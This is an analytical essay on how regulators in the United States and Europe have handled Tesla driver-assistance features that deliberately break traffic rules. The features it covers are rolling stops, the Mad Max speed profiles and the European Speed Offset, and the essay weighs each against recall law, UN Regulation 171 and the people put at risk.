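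NHTSA never had to make that case formally. It met Tesla on January 10 and 19, 2022 to discuss the function and its operating conditions. On January 20, according to Tesla's report, "a recall determination was voluntarily made". NHTSA said in a statement to The Verge that the recall followed discussions "about our concerns". The recall was voluntary in that NHTSA had issued no order, but Tesla knew the agency could start a proceeding that might lead to one.

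As a result, Tesla was the only party that formally declared a safety defect. Its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, says that the company "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety exists". Musk wrote on Twitter on February 1 that "there were no safety issues" and that the car simply slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear. His statement contradicts Tesla's declaration, and only the declaration counts legally.

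In its reply, *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), NHTSA acknowledges the recall and reminds Tesla that it may not sell affected vehicles until they are fixed. NHTSA addresses the danger in one sentence, writing that failing to stop at a stop sign "can increase the risk of a crash". It doesn't estimate the risk or consider whether the seven conditions reduced it. The recall ended this feature without deciding whether a slower or more cautious version would have been acceptable, or whether every deliberate traffic violation is a defect.

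### Was the slow roll dangerous?

The case for the feature starts with how people drive. The Federal Highway Administration's *Evaluating the Relationship Between the Driver and the Roadway* (2024) used recordings from instrumented cars, including 3,959 trips through 46 rural all-way stops. In 1,340 trips (34 percent), the driver never slowed below about 5 mph. The researchers classed these as not stopping, and would have classed a Tesla moving at the highest speed the feature allowed the same way. Across all the trips, the lowest speed near the intersection averaged about 4 mph.

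That analysis combined rolling stops with full ones, so it doesn't show how many drivers stopped completely. In *Explore Driver Behavior at Rural High-Speed All-Way Stop Control Intersections*, Liu found that drivers stopped completely in less than 15 percent of trips at six intersections around Ann Arbor, Michigan. The lowest figure comes from Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's driving software. He said at a demonstration in August 2023 that only 0.5 percent of people actually stop, according to InsideEVs' *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*.

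Drivers did much better in a recent Colorado study by a cycling group and a traffic-camera company. Bicycle Colorado's *Driver Behavior Study Exposes Violations* reports that 44.5 percent of vehicles failed to stop properly. The gap is probably due in large part to differences in what each team counted as a stop and which intersections it watched. The rural sites in the federal study had an average speed limit of about 42 mph, so Tesla's seventh condition would have excluded most of them. I wouldn't treat any of these figures as a national rate, but rolling stops are plainly common.

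Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, made the fullest case against the recall in *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype* (2022). He argued that rolling through a deserted intersection is safe, and that a car at the feature's top speed can stop in 1.1 feet. He added that many countries rarely use stop signs, relying on yield signs and roundabouts, and have better safety records than the United States. He also thought the prototype did vastly more dangerous things, and that rolling through stop signs was "just the only one that was deliberate".

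The 1.1 feet is about right for hard braking on dry pavement, but it leaves out the distance the car travels before the brakes go on. At 5.6 mph, a car covers about 4 feet in half a second. If the software misses a pedestrian and the supervising driver needs a second and a half to react, the car travels about 12 feet before it starts to slow.

Condition five requires only that the car detect no one, so the gate fails when the cameras miss a pedestrian. Templeton replied that a total failure of perception is dangerous everywhere the car drives. That's true, but the rolling stop removed the extra time that a full stop gives the software and the driver to notice the mistake.

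The size of the fleet also matters, because a risk too small for any driver to notice can still cause collisions across thousands of cars. Suppose each of the 53,822 cars made one rolling stop a day, or about 20 million a year in total, and one in 10 million of those stops ended with the car hitting somebody. The fleet would then cause about two such collisions a year. Tesla's clean record can't rule this out, because the company didn't say how many rolling stops its cars had made. Even after a million rolling stops without a collision, the true rate could plausibly be as high as three per million.

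But the same drivers would have rolled through many of those intersections themselves, often faster and with other people around. If the software replaced careless rolls with careful ones, it may have reduced total risk. Nobody published a comparison that would settle this, though Tesla was best placed to make one.

The stronger objection to the rolling stop is about who had the authority to allow it. Jack Gold, a technology analyst, told Fierce Electronics that Tesla had no justification for adding a feature that breaks traffic laws in many places, even if people normally drive that way. Templeton's evidence from yield signs and roundabouts supports asking a road authority to change the sign. Everyone at the intersection can see a yield sign, but a pedestrian at an all-way stop could not know that the approaching car was following a different rule. NHTSA's power covers danger, however, so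 the agency had no authority to rule on this objection.

### The recall of February 2023

A year later Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles, every one that had the beta software or was about to get it. This time Tesla's disagreement with NHTSA was on the record. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), NHTSA told the company on January 25 that it had concerns about four driving situations and asked it to file a recall notice. The two sides met several times, and on February 7 Tesla decided on a voluntary recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths.

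Two of the four situations were driving through certain intersections on a yellow light that had been showing for some time, and going straight from a turn-only lane. The third again involved stop signs. Tesla's report refers to "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position" at certain intersections, particularly empty ones, which a reader might take to mean that the cars stopped too briefly. But according to NHTSA's summary, which InsideEVs quoted, the cars might enter such an intersection "without coming to a complete stop".

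In the fourth situation, the software could respond poorly to changes in the posted speed limit, and NHTSA said it might not adequately account for a driver adjusting the speed to exceed that limit. The recall therefore included the speed offset, which is a designed deviation, though the rest of it looks mostly like a list of driving errors. NHTSA also stated that software that lets a vehicle exceed speed limits, or cross intersections in an "unlawful or unpredictable manner", increases the risk of a crash, which, taken at face value, covers any speed offset.

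The 2023 remedy was much narrower than the one in 2022. In 2022 Tesla removed a function, disabling rolling stops in all profiles, according to the release notes in InsideEVs. In 2023 it promised an update that would "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers". The report includes no measure of improvement, no maximum for the offset, and no commitment to remove the setting. Later versions of the software continued to exceed speed limits by design.

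One possible explanation is that drivers set the offset themselves, while the software decided at each intersection whether to roll. Templeton had pointed out that NHTSA never objected to a cruise control that drivers can set to 100 mph. But neither recall report makes this distinction, and the rolling stop also worked only if the driver had it switched on.

### Recall as a form of control

Recall worked well as a way to withdraw a deviation. Ten days after its first meeting with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to remove the rolling stop, and the fix was a free download. A republished NHTSA record, *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign* (2022), gives a completion rate of 100 percent for this recall. *Full self-driving software may cause crash* (2023) gives a rate of 96.5 percent for the larger recall.

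The recall's effect also lasted after Tesla deleted the code. Version 12 of the software, which Musk demonstrated in August 2023, replaced nearly all of more than 300,000 lines of hand-written instructions with neural networks trained on driving. In the demonstration, the car slowed at a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Musk said that Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Engineers could no longer switch off a rolling-stop feature in the code, and the training hadn't fully worked that day.

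The main weakness is timing. According to Tesla's chronology, the first meeting with NHTSA came nearly 15 months after the feature's release and eleven weeks after the release notes that mentioned rolling stops by name. Throughout that time, pedestrians and other drivers bore whatever risk there was, and no public authority had agreed to it. Alain Kornhauser, who works on autonomous vehicles at Princeton University, told AP that the recall showed NHTSA could be effective "even if Tesla should have been more responsible in the first place".

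Recall by agreement also sets very little legal precedent. NHTSA avoids proving an unreasonable risk, and the maker avoids a public finding against it, so no court tests the argument. Templeton called the agency's authority over such features unsettled. The 2016 bulletin makes a good case that NHTSA's authority covers software that is unsafe by design, but it is the agency's own reading of the act. Nobody has established that a 5 mph roll through an empty intersection poses an unreasonable risk.

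Another manufacturer could learn from the two recalls that NHTSA will object to a rolling stop but may leave a speed offset in place. The recalls don't specify how far over the limit a car may go. When NHTSA began investigating Tesla's software again in October 2025, it defined the alleged defect partly as behavior that "may constitute a traffic violation". That definition ties defect law more closely to traffic law but still doesn't set a maximum offset. Tesla had no federal maximum to design to when it added a faster profile called Mad Max.

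## Should the user choose how far a car breaks the rules?

Tesla had used the name Mad Max before, for a much milder setting. In 2018, Mad Max was an option in Navigate on Autopilot, which followed a route along highways and suggested lane changes. The option determined how far the car had to fall below the driver's chosen cruising speed before it suggested passing a slower vehicle. With Mild, the car had to be well below that speed, while with Mad Max it only had to be slightly below. According to Electrek's *Tesla brings back ‘Mad Max’ ‘Full Self-Driving’ mode that ignores speed limits*, Elon Musk presented the setting as a more aggressive way through difficult traffic and mentioned Los Angeles. Frequent lane changes may annoy other drivers, but they are usually legal.

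Two of the three profiles from October 2021 went further and allowed rolling stops until the recall. In October 2025, version 14 of Tesla's software added Sloth, which is slower than Chill, and about a week later an update added a new Mad Max profile with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY".

| Period | Choices | What the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Disabled, Mild, Average, Mad Max | How readily the car suggests passing |
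| 2021 | Chill, Average, Assertive | Following distance, lane changes, rolling stops (until 2022) |
| Since October 2025 | Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry, Mad Max | Speed and lane changes |

In these release notes, Tesla defines a new profile only by comparing it with an adjacent one. A driver can tell that Mad Max is faster than Hurry, but not how many miles per hour above the limit either will go on a particular street. Electrek reported that within a day of the release, people had seen cars in Mad Max rolling through stop signs and driving more than 15 mph over the limit. A few sightings don't show how often this happens. The rolling stops are odd because Tesla had removed them from every profile in 2022. The newer neural networks may have learned them from human drivers.

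Other makers also let drivers speed, but usually the driver chooses a number. *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, found that no system then on the market stopped drivers from setting a speed above the limit. Ford and BMW sell cruise control that reads speed signs and lets the driver add a fixed margin. General Motors caps its hands-free system, Super Cruise, at 85 mph, which is the highest speed limit in the country, on a toll road in Texas, so drivers can still speed almost everywhere else. Drivers using these systems know what speed or margin they have asked for, whereas drivers using Tesla's current profiles choose a style and the software works out the speed.

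### What NHTSA has done about it

NHTSA made a limited response to Mad Max within weeks. Shepardson, in *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode*, reported for Reuters that the agency was gathering information from Tesla. In the same statement, NHTSA said that the human behind the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" and for obeying traffic law. The agency does not appear to have published any finding about the profile since.

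This inquiry is separate from a formal investigation that NHTSA opened on October 7, 2025, about a week before the new Mad Max existed. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers every Tesla equipped with the software, an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most reports concerned cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car apparently stopped completely, then drove into the intersection while the light was still red.

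The formal investigation also starts from the premise that the driver is fully responsible. But NHTSA then asks whether the software can act so unexpectedly that the driver has no time to correct it, and so cannot carry out that responsibility. This is a sensible way to examine a car that sets off against a red light. It works less well for speeding under Mad Max, because a driver who picked the fastest profile expected the car to go fast. If NHTSA defines a defect by surprise, it could therefore miss violations that a maker offers openly, although it might still cover a rolled stop sign that the driver did not know the profile allowed.

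NHTSA's later *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent that December, follows the same approach. It defines the alleged defect as a wrong response to traffic signals, signs or lane markings, or a failure to warn the driver properly. Ignoring a speed-limit sign would fit that definition, but speeding is not among the four kinds of violation the request lists. NHTSA asked for 33 pieces of information about each incident, including the software version and the car's speed when it first alerted the driver, but not the driving profile. It did ask Tesla to list every warning the car gives when it takes an action that may break a traffic law, and the opening document allows NHTSA to consider other types of violation.

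The investigation has moved slowly. Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) extended the deadline to April 13 for two of them, which covered Tesla's own tests of the alleged defect and its changes to the software. As of September 2, the number of reports had grown to about 80, according to *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 新浪网. The case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and had not led to a recall. NHTSA upgraded another investigation of the same software in March 2026, but that one concerns poor visibility.

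### Who gets the ticket

Police can hold a driver responsible for speeding even when he says the car was driving itself. In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, released body-camera footage of a traffic stop after they clocked a Tesla at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. Carscoops' *Tesla Driver Caught At 64 In A 45* reports that the driver told the officer, "I wasn't driving", blamed Autopilot and demanded a supervisor. The officer replied that he could blame the car all he wanted but was still in charge, and the driver received a speeding citation. TechRadar's *I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on* reports that the department released the video with the message that driver assistance "does not replace the driver".

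It is less clear who chose 64 mph. The driver said he was using Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system, in which the driver sets the cruising speed. TechRadar reported that the car was using Full Self-Driving, in which a profile may have determined the speed, but neither account names a profile. Who chose the speed matters a good deal for blame, but the officer needed only the measured speed and the fact that the man was in the driver's seat.

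This weakens a common argument for user choice, that the driver should choose because the driver is liable. The driver in Parker would have been liable whether he had picked the speed, picked a profile, or left every setting unchanged. The argument could justify giving him a way to hold the car to the limit, but it doesn't follow that he should also have a way to exceed it.

The driver normally pays the ticket, but a maker cannot rely on the driver's legal duty to shield it from all liability for a crash. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla partly liable for a crash in which a car on Autopilot ran a stop sign, killing one person and seriously injuring another. The driver had been pressing the accelerator while looking for a dropped phone. The jury assigned two thirds of the fault to him and one third to Tesla, which was ordered to pay about $243 million, including punitive damages. A federal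 judge later upheld the verdict, 新浪网 reports.

NHTSA also can't point to a human driver when the car has none. In October 2026 it opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed past schools (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The evidence is thin, with four incidents and no crashes, and the agency has until about January 21, 2027 to decide whether to investigate (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026).

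### Do such settings make people speed?

The closest evidence comes from adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver sets and slows down for the car in front. IIHS researchers used recordings of 40 Boston-area drivers, who each spent about four weeks driving either a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control or a Volvo S90 that could also keep itself in its lane. On limited-access highways, drivers were 24 percent more likely to speed with the systems on.

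*Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering* (Monfort, Reagan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the likelihood of speeding was 95 percent with adaptive cruise control and 77 percent in manual driving, so most of these drivers sped even without the system. The system also made them exceed the limit by slightly more. The difference was greatest in 55 mph zones, where speeders averaged about 8 mph over the limit and assistance added a little more than 1 mph.

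IIHS estimated that the additional 1 mph raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 10 percent. The researchers calculated this number with a formula and did not study crashes. It looks a bit high, since the power model with an exponent of four gives about 6.5 percent for an increase from 63 to 64 mph. Neither calculation includes the possible benefits of the system, which may keep a longer distance from the car in front and brake sooner than a person would.

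The drivers also chose when to switch the system on. If people tend to use cruise control when they plan to drive fast, some of the difference was there before they switched it on. The researchers compared driving in free-flowing traffic, which keeps congestion from being mistaken for careful manual driving but doesn't remove this problem. The result is still plausible, and the design of the controls may be one cause. Both cars let drivers change the set speed in steps of 5 mph, so someone in a 55 mph zone who wants to go slightly faster can press once and be doing 60.

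Tesla's profiles could have a larger effect, because a cruise-control user has to enter an illegal speed to break the limit, while a Mad Max user need not know what speed the car will choose. They could also have a smaller effect, because Sloth and Chill may slow down some people who would otherwise speed. Nobody seems to have published crash rates or even average speeds by profile.

Tesla's published safety figures can't show how safe each profile is, because they combine all the profiles. 新浪网 cites the company's figure of one major crash per 5.3 million miles and the critics' reply that comparing it with all human driving is unfair, because people use the software mostly on easy roads. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that called Tesla's safety analysis "weak and misleading" and complained of dangerous gaps in the agency's data.

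The crash reports that makers must file with NHTSA don't help much either. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched one of these reports to a July 2025 crash in New Jersey that killed an 82-year-old driver. Local news had described an ordinary crash, but Tesla's filing confirmed that driver assistance had been engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. Tesla had redacted other fields, and the public version of these reports has no column for the driving profile, so even without redactions the report might not show whether the driver had chosen Chill or Mad Max.

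Counting crashes by profile would help but could easily mislead, because people may choose Mad Max mostly on highways, where crashes per mile are rarer, or mostly when they are late and driving badly. For a better study, Tesla could use a software update to lower one profile's top speed in a random half of the fleet, then compare crashes in the two halves. The study would also show whether people who lose the faster setting slow down or just press the accelerator.

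### What the driver knows and what others risk

The best argument for user choice may be that some drivers would speed anyway. IIHS raised the possibility that a stricter system would discourage risky drivers from using the technology at all. If a person who picks Mad Max would otherwise drive just as fast by hand, software that monitors every direction and can't be distracted by a phone could make the trip safer. The strength of this argument depends on how many users would have sped anyway and how many speed because the car makes it easy. The Boston figures suggest that some users are in the second group, but they don't show the proportion for Tesla.

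Drivers also have information that the software lacks. One may be taking a bleeding child to hospital, and another may have heard that a bridge ahead is icy. The icy bridge is a reason to let people choose slower settings, which hardly anyone objects to. The driver going to hospital has a reason to go faster, but can already do that by pressing the accelerator. That takes continuous effort from someone who is presumably paying attention, and the extra speed ends when the foot comes up. A profile picked in the garage, by contrast, stays in effect on street after street, even though the driver didn't choose it with those streets in mind.

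Most of the danger from a fast profile on a city street falls on people outside the car, who don't get to choose the profile. The driver may accept a higher risk for himself, but not for a cyclist. He also knows why he is in a hurry but not who is about to step off the curb.

The maker also influences the choice by deciding which options exist and what to call them. Tesla named its fastest profile Mad Max, after films about violent driving. Shepardson reported that the company also shared a post that praised the car for weaving through traffic and said, "If you are running late, this is the mode for you." A company that promotes a setting for this purpose shares in the decision to use it, whatever the owner's manual says about the driver's responsibility. American authorities can act against misleading names. In December 2025 a California administrative judge found the name "Full Self-Driving"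 false, and Tesla later added "Supervised" in its marketing there. But the name Mad Max is hardly misleading, so truth-in-advertising rules may be of little use against it.

Finally, a faster profile makes supervision harder. A driver who takes a second and a half to react travels about 99 feet in that time at 45 mph, and about 141 feet at 64 mph. Choosing the higher speed therefore also reduces the driver's own chance to catch the software's mistakes. NHTSA's investigation began because drivers sometimes had too little time to catch them, and it covers cars in every profile.

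### The ethical knob and the prisoner's dilemma

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about a similar choice in a much rarer situation, where an automated car cannot avoid a crash and must put either its passenger or somebody else at risk. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed the passenger's dial that Reed and colleagues later rejected. The dial runs from favoring other people to favoring the passenger, with every life counted equally in the middle. Their argument for the dial is partly legal. If a manufacturer programs every car to sacrifice one person for another, it has decided in advance who dies. With the dial, the passenger decides, as a human driver would, and carries the moral and legal burden.

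In *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued against a personal ethics setting because they thought free choice would leave everyone worse off. Suppose two drivers, A and B, can each choose a setting that minimizes total harm or one that protects the car's own passenger. The table gives invented numbers for each driver's yearly risk of death, in deaths per million, with A's first.

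| | B minimizes total harm | B protects B |
|---|---|---|
| **A minimizes total harm** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A protects A** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The selfish setting lowers A's risk from 2 to 1 if B doesn't choose it, and from 4 to 3 if B does. The same is true for B, so both choose it and each faces a risk of 3, although each would have faced a risk of only 2 if neither had chosen it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even a driver who wants to minimize total harm has a reason to choose the selfish setting, because other drivers could otherwise take advantage. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose one setting, and that drivers should welcome this out of self-interest.

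Speeding can create the same dilemma. Suppose each driver who speeds gains 3 points from the time saved, but the added risk takes 2 points from that driver and 2 from the other. A driver who speeds alone comes out 1 point ahead, and the other loses 2. If both speed, each ends up with 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so both would have been better off at the limit. In general, the dilemma arises when the time saved is worth more than the added risk to oneself but less than the combined risk to both drivers.

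Real speeding often fails this condition. Unlike a selfish crash setting, which protects the person who chooses it, speeding endangers the driver as well as others. On a clear road, driving ten miles at 64 mph instead of 45 saves about four minutes. If the added risk to the driver outweighs the value of those minutes to him, he is making a mistake, and better information might persuade him to slow down without a mandate. Kloeden's estimate that risk roughly doubles with each 5 km/h above 60 on urban roads suggests such mistakes could be quite common.

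The table can't represent pedestrians, who have no setting to choose and can't retaliate against a fast car. Gogoll and Müller can tell drivers that a mandatory setting is a bargain that benefits each of them, but a driver who never walks along the street where he speeds may gain very little. The case for restraining him then rests on other people's right not to bear the risk, which is a good reason for a rule but doesn't appeal to his self-interest.

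If keeping to the limit among faster cars is dangerous, as Dolgov argued, each driver is safest matching the speed of surrounding traffic. This creates a coordination problem, because everyone might prefer a slower road but nobody wants to slow down first. A mandatory setting could solve it, but only once most cars had one.

The largest difference is that the knob would fill a gap in the law, which doesn't tell a car whom to favor in an unavoidable crash. For speed, the legislature has already imposed the mandatory setting, which is the posted limit. A profile that exceeds it lets individual drivers opt out of a rule made partly for other people's benefit. Defenders of the profiles can reply that few drivers treat the posted limit as the real rule and that police tolerate a small excess. That is a fair defense of going a few miles per hour over the limit, but a poor defense of going 15 mph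 or more over.

A driver can reasonably choose any speed up to the limit, since the law already allows that choice. Above the limit, someone needs to represent the people put at risk when the maximum speed is set, and neither the driver nor Tesla has that job. In the United States, Tesla decides how fast its Mad Max setting will go. A driver who selects it takes legal responsibility for a speed he has not seen, so Tesla should at least show him the number first.

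## How much speeding may a regulator approve in advance?

In Europe, Tesla needed a public authority's approval before it could offer drivers a setting for speeding. It doesn't offer Mad Max or its other American profiles there. European drivers have two functions instead, Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed, according to Claims Journal (2026). The authority, RDW, approved both in April 2026 as part of the system Tesla then called FSD (Supervised).

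The percentage a driver picks with Speed Offset sets only the car's maximum speed. Traficom points out that the car doesn't hold that speed the way cruise control would, because the software keeps adapting to the situation on the road.

Contextual Max Speed has no percentage to choose. Traficom describes it as a fallback that matches the car's speed to other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate. Claims Journal says more broadly that it adjusts to traffic flow. Under Traficom's description, the car may break no rule that its software has detected, because it follows traffic only when it lacks a reliable limit. Under the broader description, the car could also read the limit correctly and exceed it to keep up with faster traffic, which is the behavior Google described in 2014.

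The ceiling on the offset was 50 percent until November 2026 and is now 10 percent:

| Posted limit | Highest speed with 50 percent | Highest speed with 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 120 km/h | 88 km/h |

Suppose a child steps into a 30 km/h street 14 meters ahead of a car, which starts to brake hard one second later. At 30 km/h, the car stops just in time. If it was traveling at 33 km/h, it hits the child at about 15 km/h, and if it was traveling at 45 km/h, it hits the child at about 42 km/h. In this example, the new ceiling removes most but not all of the added danger.

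The 50 percent margin never applied in full on the fastest roads. In Finland, according to Traficom, the system can't exceed the national motorway maximum of 120 km/h, so where the motorway limit is 100, a driver could gain only 20 km/h instead of 50. Drivers could use the whole margin on roads with a limit of 80 or less, which are the roads that have pedestrians, cyclists and oncoming cars.

### The reasons for having an offset

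Traficom reports two justifications for the feature. One is that the software sometimes gets the speed limit wrong, and the driver needs some leeway to stop the car from going too slowly. The other, from Tesla, is that a car driving strictly at the limit could disrupt traffic when everyone else is going faster.

The first justification works only for large offsets. If the software misreads an 80 sign as a 50, a 50 percent offset brings the car up to 75, but a 10 percent offset brings it up to only 55, which hardly helps. Even a large offset is a clumsy remedy, because it stays on after the next sign, which the software may read correctly. It also makes the opposite mistake worse. With a 50 percent offset, a car that mistakes a 30 zone for a 50 road could do 75 there. A driver who notices a wrong limit can instead press the accelerator, or set the correct speed if the car allows it.

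Once the ceiling fell to 10 percent, then, only the argument about traffic flow was left, and it has little force away from motorways.

### What UN Regulation 171 forbids

In September 2026 the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked the European Commission and the member states to reject both speed functions. ETSC's legal charge is in the title of *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). The UN rule at issue is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international standard for driver assistance that steers and controls speed at the same time.

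The regulation lets a driver set a maximum speed above the posted limit, up to the highest limit in the country, and requires only that the car show a visual signal while it exceeds the posted limit. But two clauses restrict how long that choice lasts. When the car detects a new limit below its current maximum, it must automatically lower the maximum to the new limit. And the system "shall not enable the driver to set a default offset" above the detected limit.

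Take a driver on a 50 km/h road who wants to do 60 and then enters a 30 zone. If she set 60 as her maximum speed, the car slows to 30, and she has to act again if she wants to speed there too. With a 20 percent offset, the car would go from 60 to 36 without any action from her. The UN rule therefore accepts a decision to speed on a particular road and rules out a standing instruction to speed on all of them. This is a sensible place to draw the line, since the driver can at least see the road she is deciding about. (A maker may add a feature that lets the driver reject a change of maximum speed, but that too takes a decision at the time.)

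Under this text, ETSC is right about the offset. The driver sets it, and it raises the car's maximum above every limit the software detects. Tesla could argue that the offset has not been a "default" since November, because it now resets to zero each time the car starts. That reading is possible but weak, because once the driver sets the offset, the car still applies it automatically to each new limit for the rest of the trip.

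Contextual Max Speed doesn't fit the regulation either, because the maximum speed may come only from the driver's setting or the detected limit, not from the speed of the surrounding cars. Tesla can cite a more general clause, under which makers should avoid disrupting the flow of traffic by adapting to it "in an appropriate safety-oriented way". But it would be odd if this general aim overrode the specific speed rules that follow it.

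Another clause lets makers apply "technically reasonable tolerances", for instance because speedometers are inaccurate. European speedometers may overstate the true speed by up to 10 percent plus 4 km/h, so a car that shows 55 km/h could be doing 50 or less. But the clause concerns warning thresholds and operating limits that the maker declares to the authority, and a 10 percent margin that a driver selects in order to go faster is hard to describe as a measurement tolerance.

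At a UN working session in September 2023, OICA, the carmakers' international association, argued to the drafters that the driver should decide on speeds, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which collects documents on vehicle rules. OICA cited misread limits, ambiguous situations, traffic flow and speedometer error, much the same reasons that Traficom heard three years later. The carmakers got the driver-set maximum speed in the final regulation, but not the standing offset.

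EU law on ordinary cars also leaves the final decision on speed to the driver. Every new car must have intelligent speed assistance, which detects the speed limit and, when the driver exceeds it, gives a warning or makes the accelerator pedal push back. The driver can override the system or turn it off, but it turns back on the next time the car starts. The recitals of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* describe it as a "best-effort" aid and hold the driver responsible for obeying traffic rules at all times.

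These rules mostly weaken the case for the offset, though a defender could cite them as proof that Europe already tolerates technology that lets people speed. Intelligent speed assistance leaves the driver free to press the accelerator and speed, whereas the offset makes the car do the accelerating. The two systems also conflict, since a car with both could warn its driver about a speed that its own software is holding.

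### Whether the exemption covers the offset

A breach of Regulation 171 doesn't make RDW's approval unlawful, because Article 39 exists for products that conflict with existing rules. It matters more whether the offset meets the conditions for an exemption. *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation by two RDW officials (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), quotes those conditions. The maker must prove equivalent safety with test results and explain why a new technology is incompatible with the rule.

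Gouweleeuw and Mostert's explanation of the incompatibility concerns end-to-end systems, in which one large machine-learning model turns sensor data directly into steering and speed commands. They argue that it is sometimes not practical for regulators to bind such a model to specific limits, and that traditional tests suit it poorly because they rely on repeating the same run. This argument is fair for many of the model's behaviors, such as how much room it leaves beside a parked van.

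Speed Offset has a weak claim to be a product of the new technology. The driver enters the percentage, and Tesla needed only a software update to lower the ceiling from 50 percent to 10. The same software keeps to 120 km/h on Finnish motorways. If Tesla can hold the car to 10 percent above the limit, it can presumably hold it to the limit just as well. Contextual Max Speed has a stronger claim, and Tesla did ask for an exemption that lets the software adjust the maximum speed in certain cases.

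Article 39's safety condition sets the standard as the safety "provided by the requirements in respect of which an exemption is sought". Testing the offset against that standard means comparing a Tesla that has it with an otherwise identical Tesla that doesn't. In its June 2026 explanation, RDW reports a different comparison, between recent Teslas without the system and test cars that had it. The evidence included 1.8 million km of driving in Europe, and RDW added more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours.

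That is a substantial amount of testing, and it may well show that the package as a whole is at least as safe as what it replaces, but it can't show how the offset affects safety. If the software prevents enough crashes by watching the road in every direction, the package could pass comfortably even if the speeding function made it somewhat less safe. Tesla's own safety studies have the same gap, because they break down crash rates by road type, period and whether the software or a person was driving, but not by offset. Tesla also acknowledges that the studies don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was.

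RDW added that nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". The Netherlands has roughly five road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometers, so 24 million km of ordinary driving would on average produce about 0.12 deaths. The system would therefore probably have had no fatal crashes even if it were several times more dangerous than a human driver. The record is more informative about minor crashes, depending on which ones RDW considers relevant.

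ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* objects more broadly that no public evidence supports RDW's claim that the system improves road safety. It adds that independent research has found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. RDW answers that it can't always publish details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval. Confidentiality may be justified for the design of a neural network, but it is harder to see what trade secret RDW would reveal by publishing crash and speed figures for each level of offset.

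RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly and can impose measures if the data look bad, a tool NHTSA lacked when Tesla released the rolling stop. If those reports include the offset in use, RDW could answer the question that the approval tests left open.

### The test near Brussels

The most specific road evidence comes from Johanna.be, a Belgian organization that tested the system over about 400 km near Brussels. The car sped in 55 percent of the 30 km/h zones, averaging 44 km/h, which is 47 percent over the limit and far more than measurement error could explain.

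How much the average of 44 km/h in a 30 zone counts against the offset depends on which offset the testers had set. With 50 percent, the car's maximum was 45 km/h, so the software would have used almost the whole margin. With an offset of zero, the same average would suggest another cause. The software might have missed the 30 sign, assumed the usual urban limit of 50 and slowed a little for traffic, or Contextual Max Speed might have followed local drivers who were speeding.

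A tester can separate these explanations fairly easily by filming the car's screen, because Regulation 171 requires the car to display the limit it has detected at all times. If the screen showed 30 while the car did 44, the speeding came from a designed function and perhaps a driver who used it. If the screen showed 50, the software had misread the limit, and lowering the ceiling on the offset would not fix it. A second drive with the offset at zero and Contextual Max Speed off would show how much speeding comes from errors alone.

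This matters for the November changes because a correctly detected 30 km/h limit with a 10 percent offset allows at most 33 km/h. If cars with the new software still average around 44 km/h in such zones, the offset isn't the reason. The 55 percent figure should also be compared with human drivers, many of whom exceed 30 km/h on the same streets. But residents gain little from a new technology that also speeds.

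### How 50 percent became 10

ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (2026) reports that by the end of May, Lithuania had become the first country to recognize the Dutch approval, followed by Estonia. An Estonian transport official told Reuters that speeding remained a concern, but that Estonia had approved the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility. Denmark and Belgium also allowed the system.

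The Estonian reasoning matches Tesla's manual and RDW's own position on who gets the fine. But it doesn't address Article 39's condition that the exempted system be as safe as one that follows the rule, because a car at 45 km/h poses the same risk to a pedestrian whoever is legally responsible for its speed.

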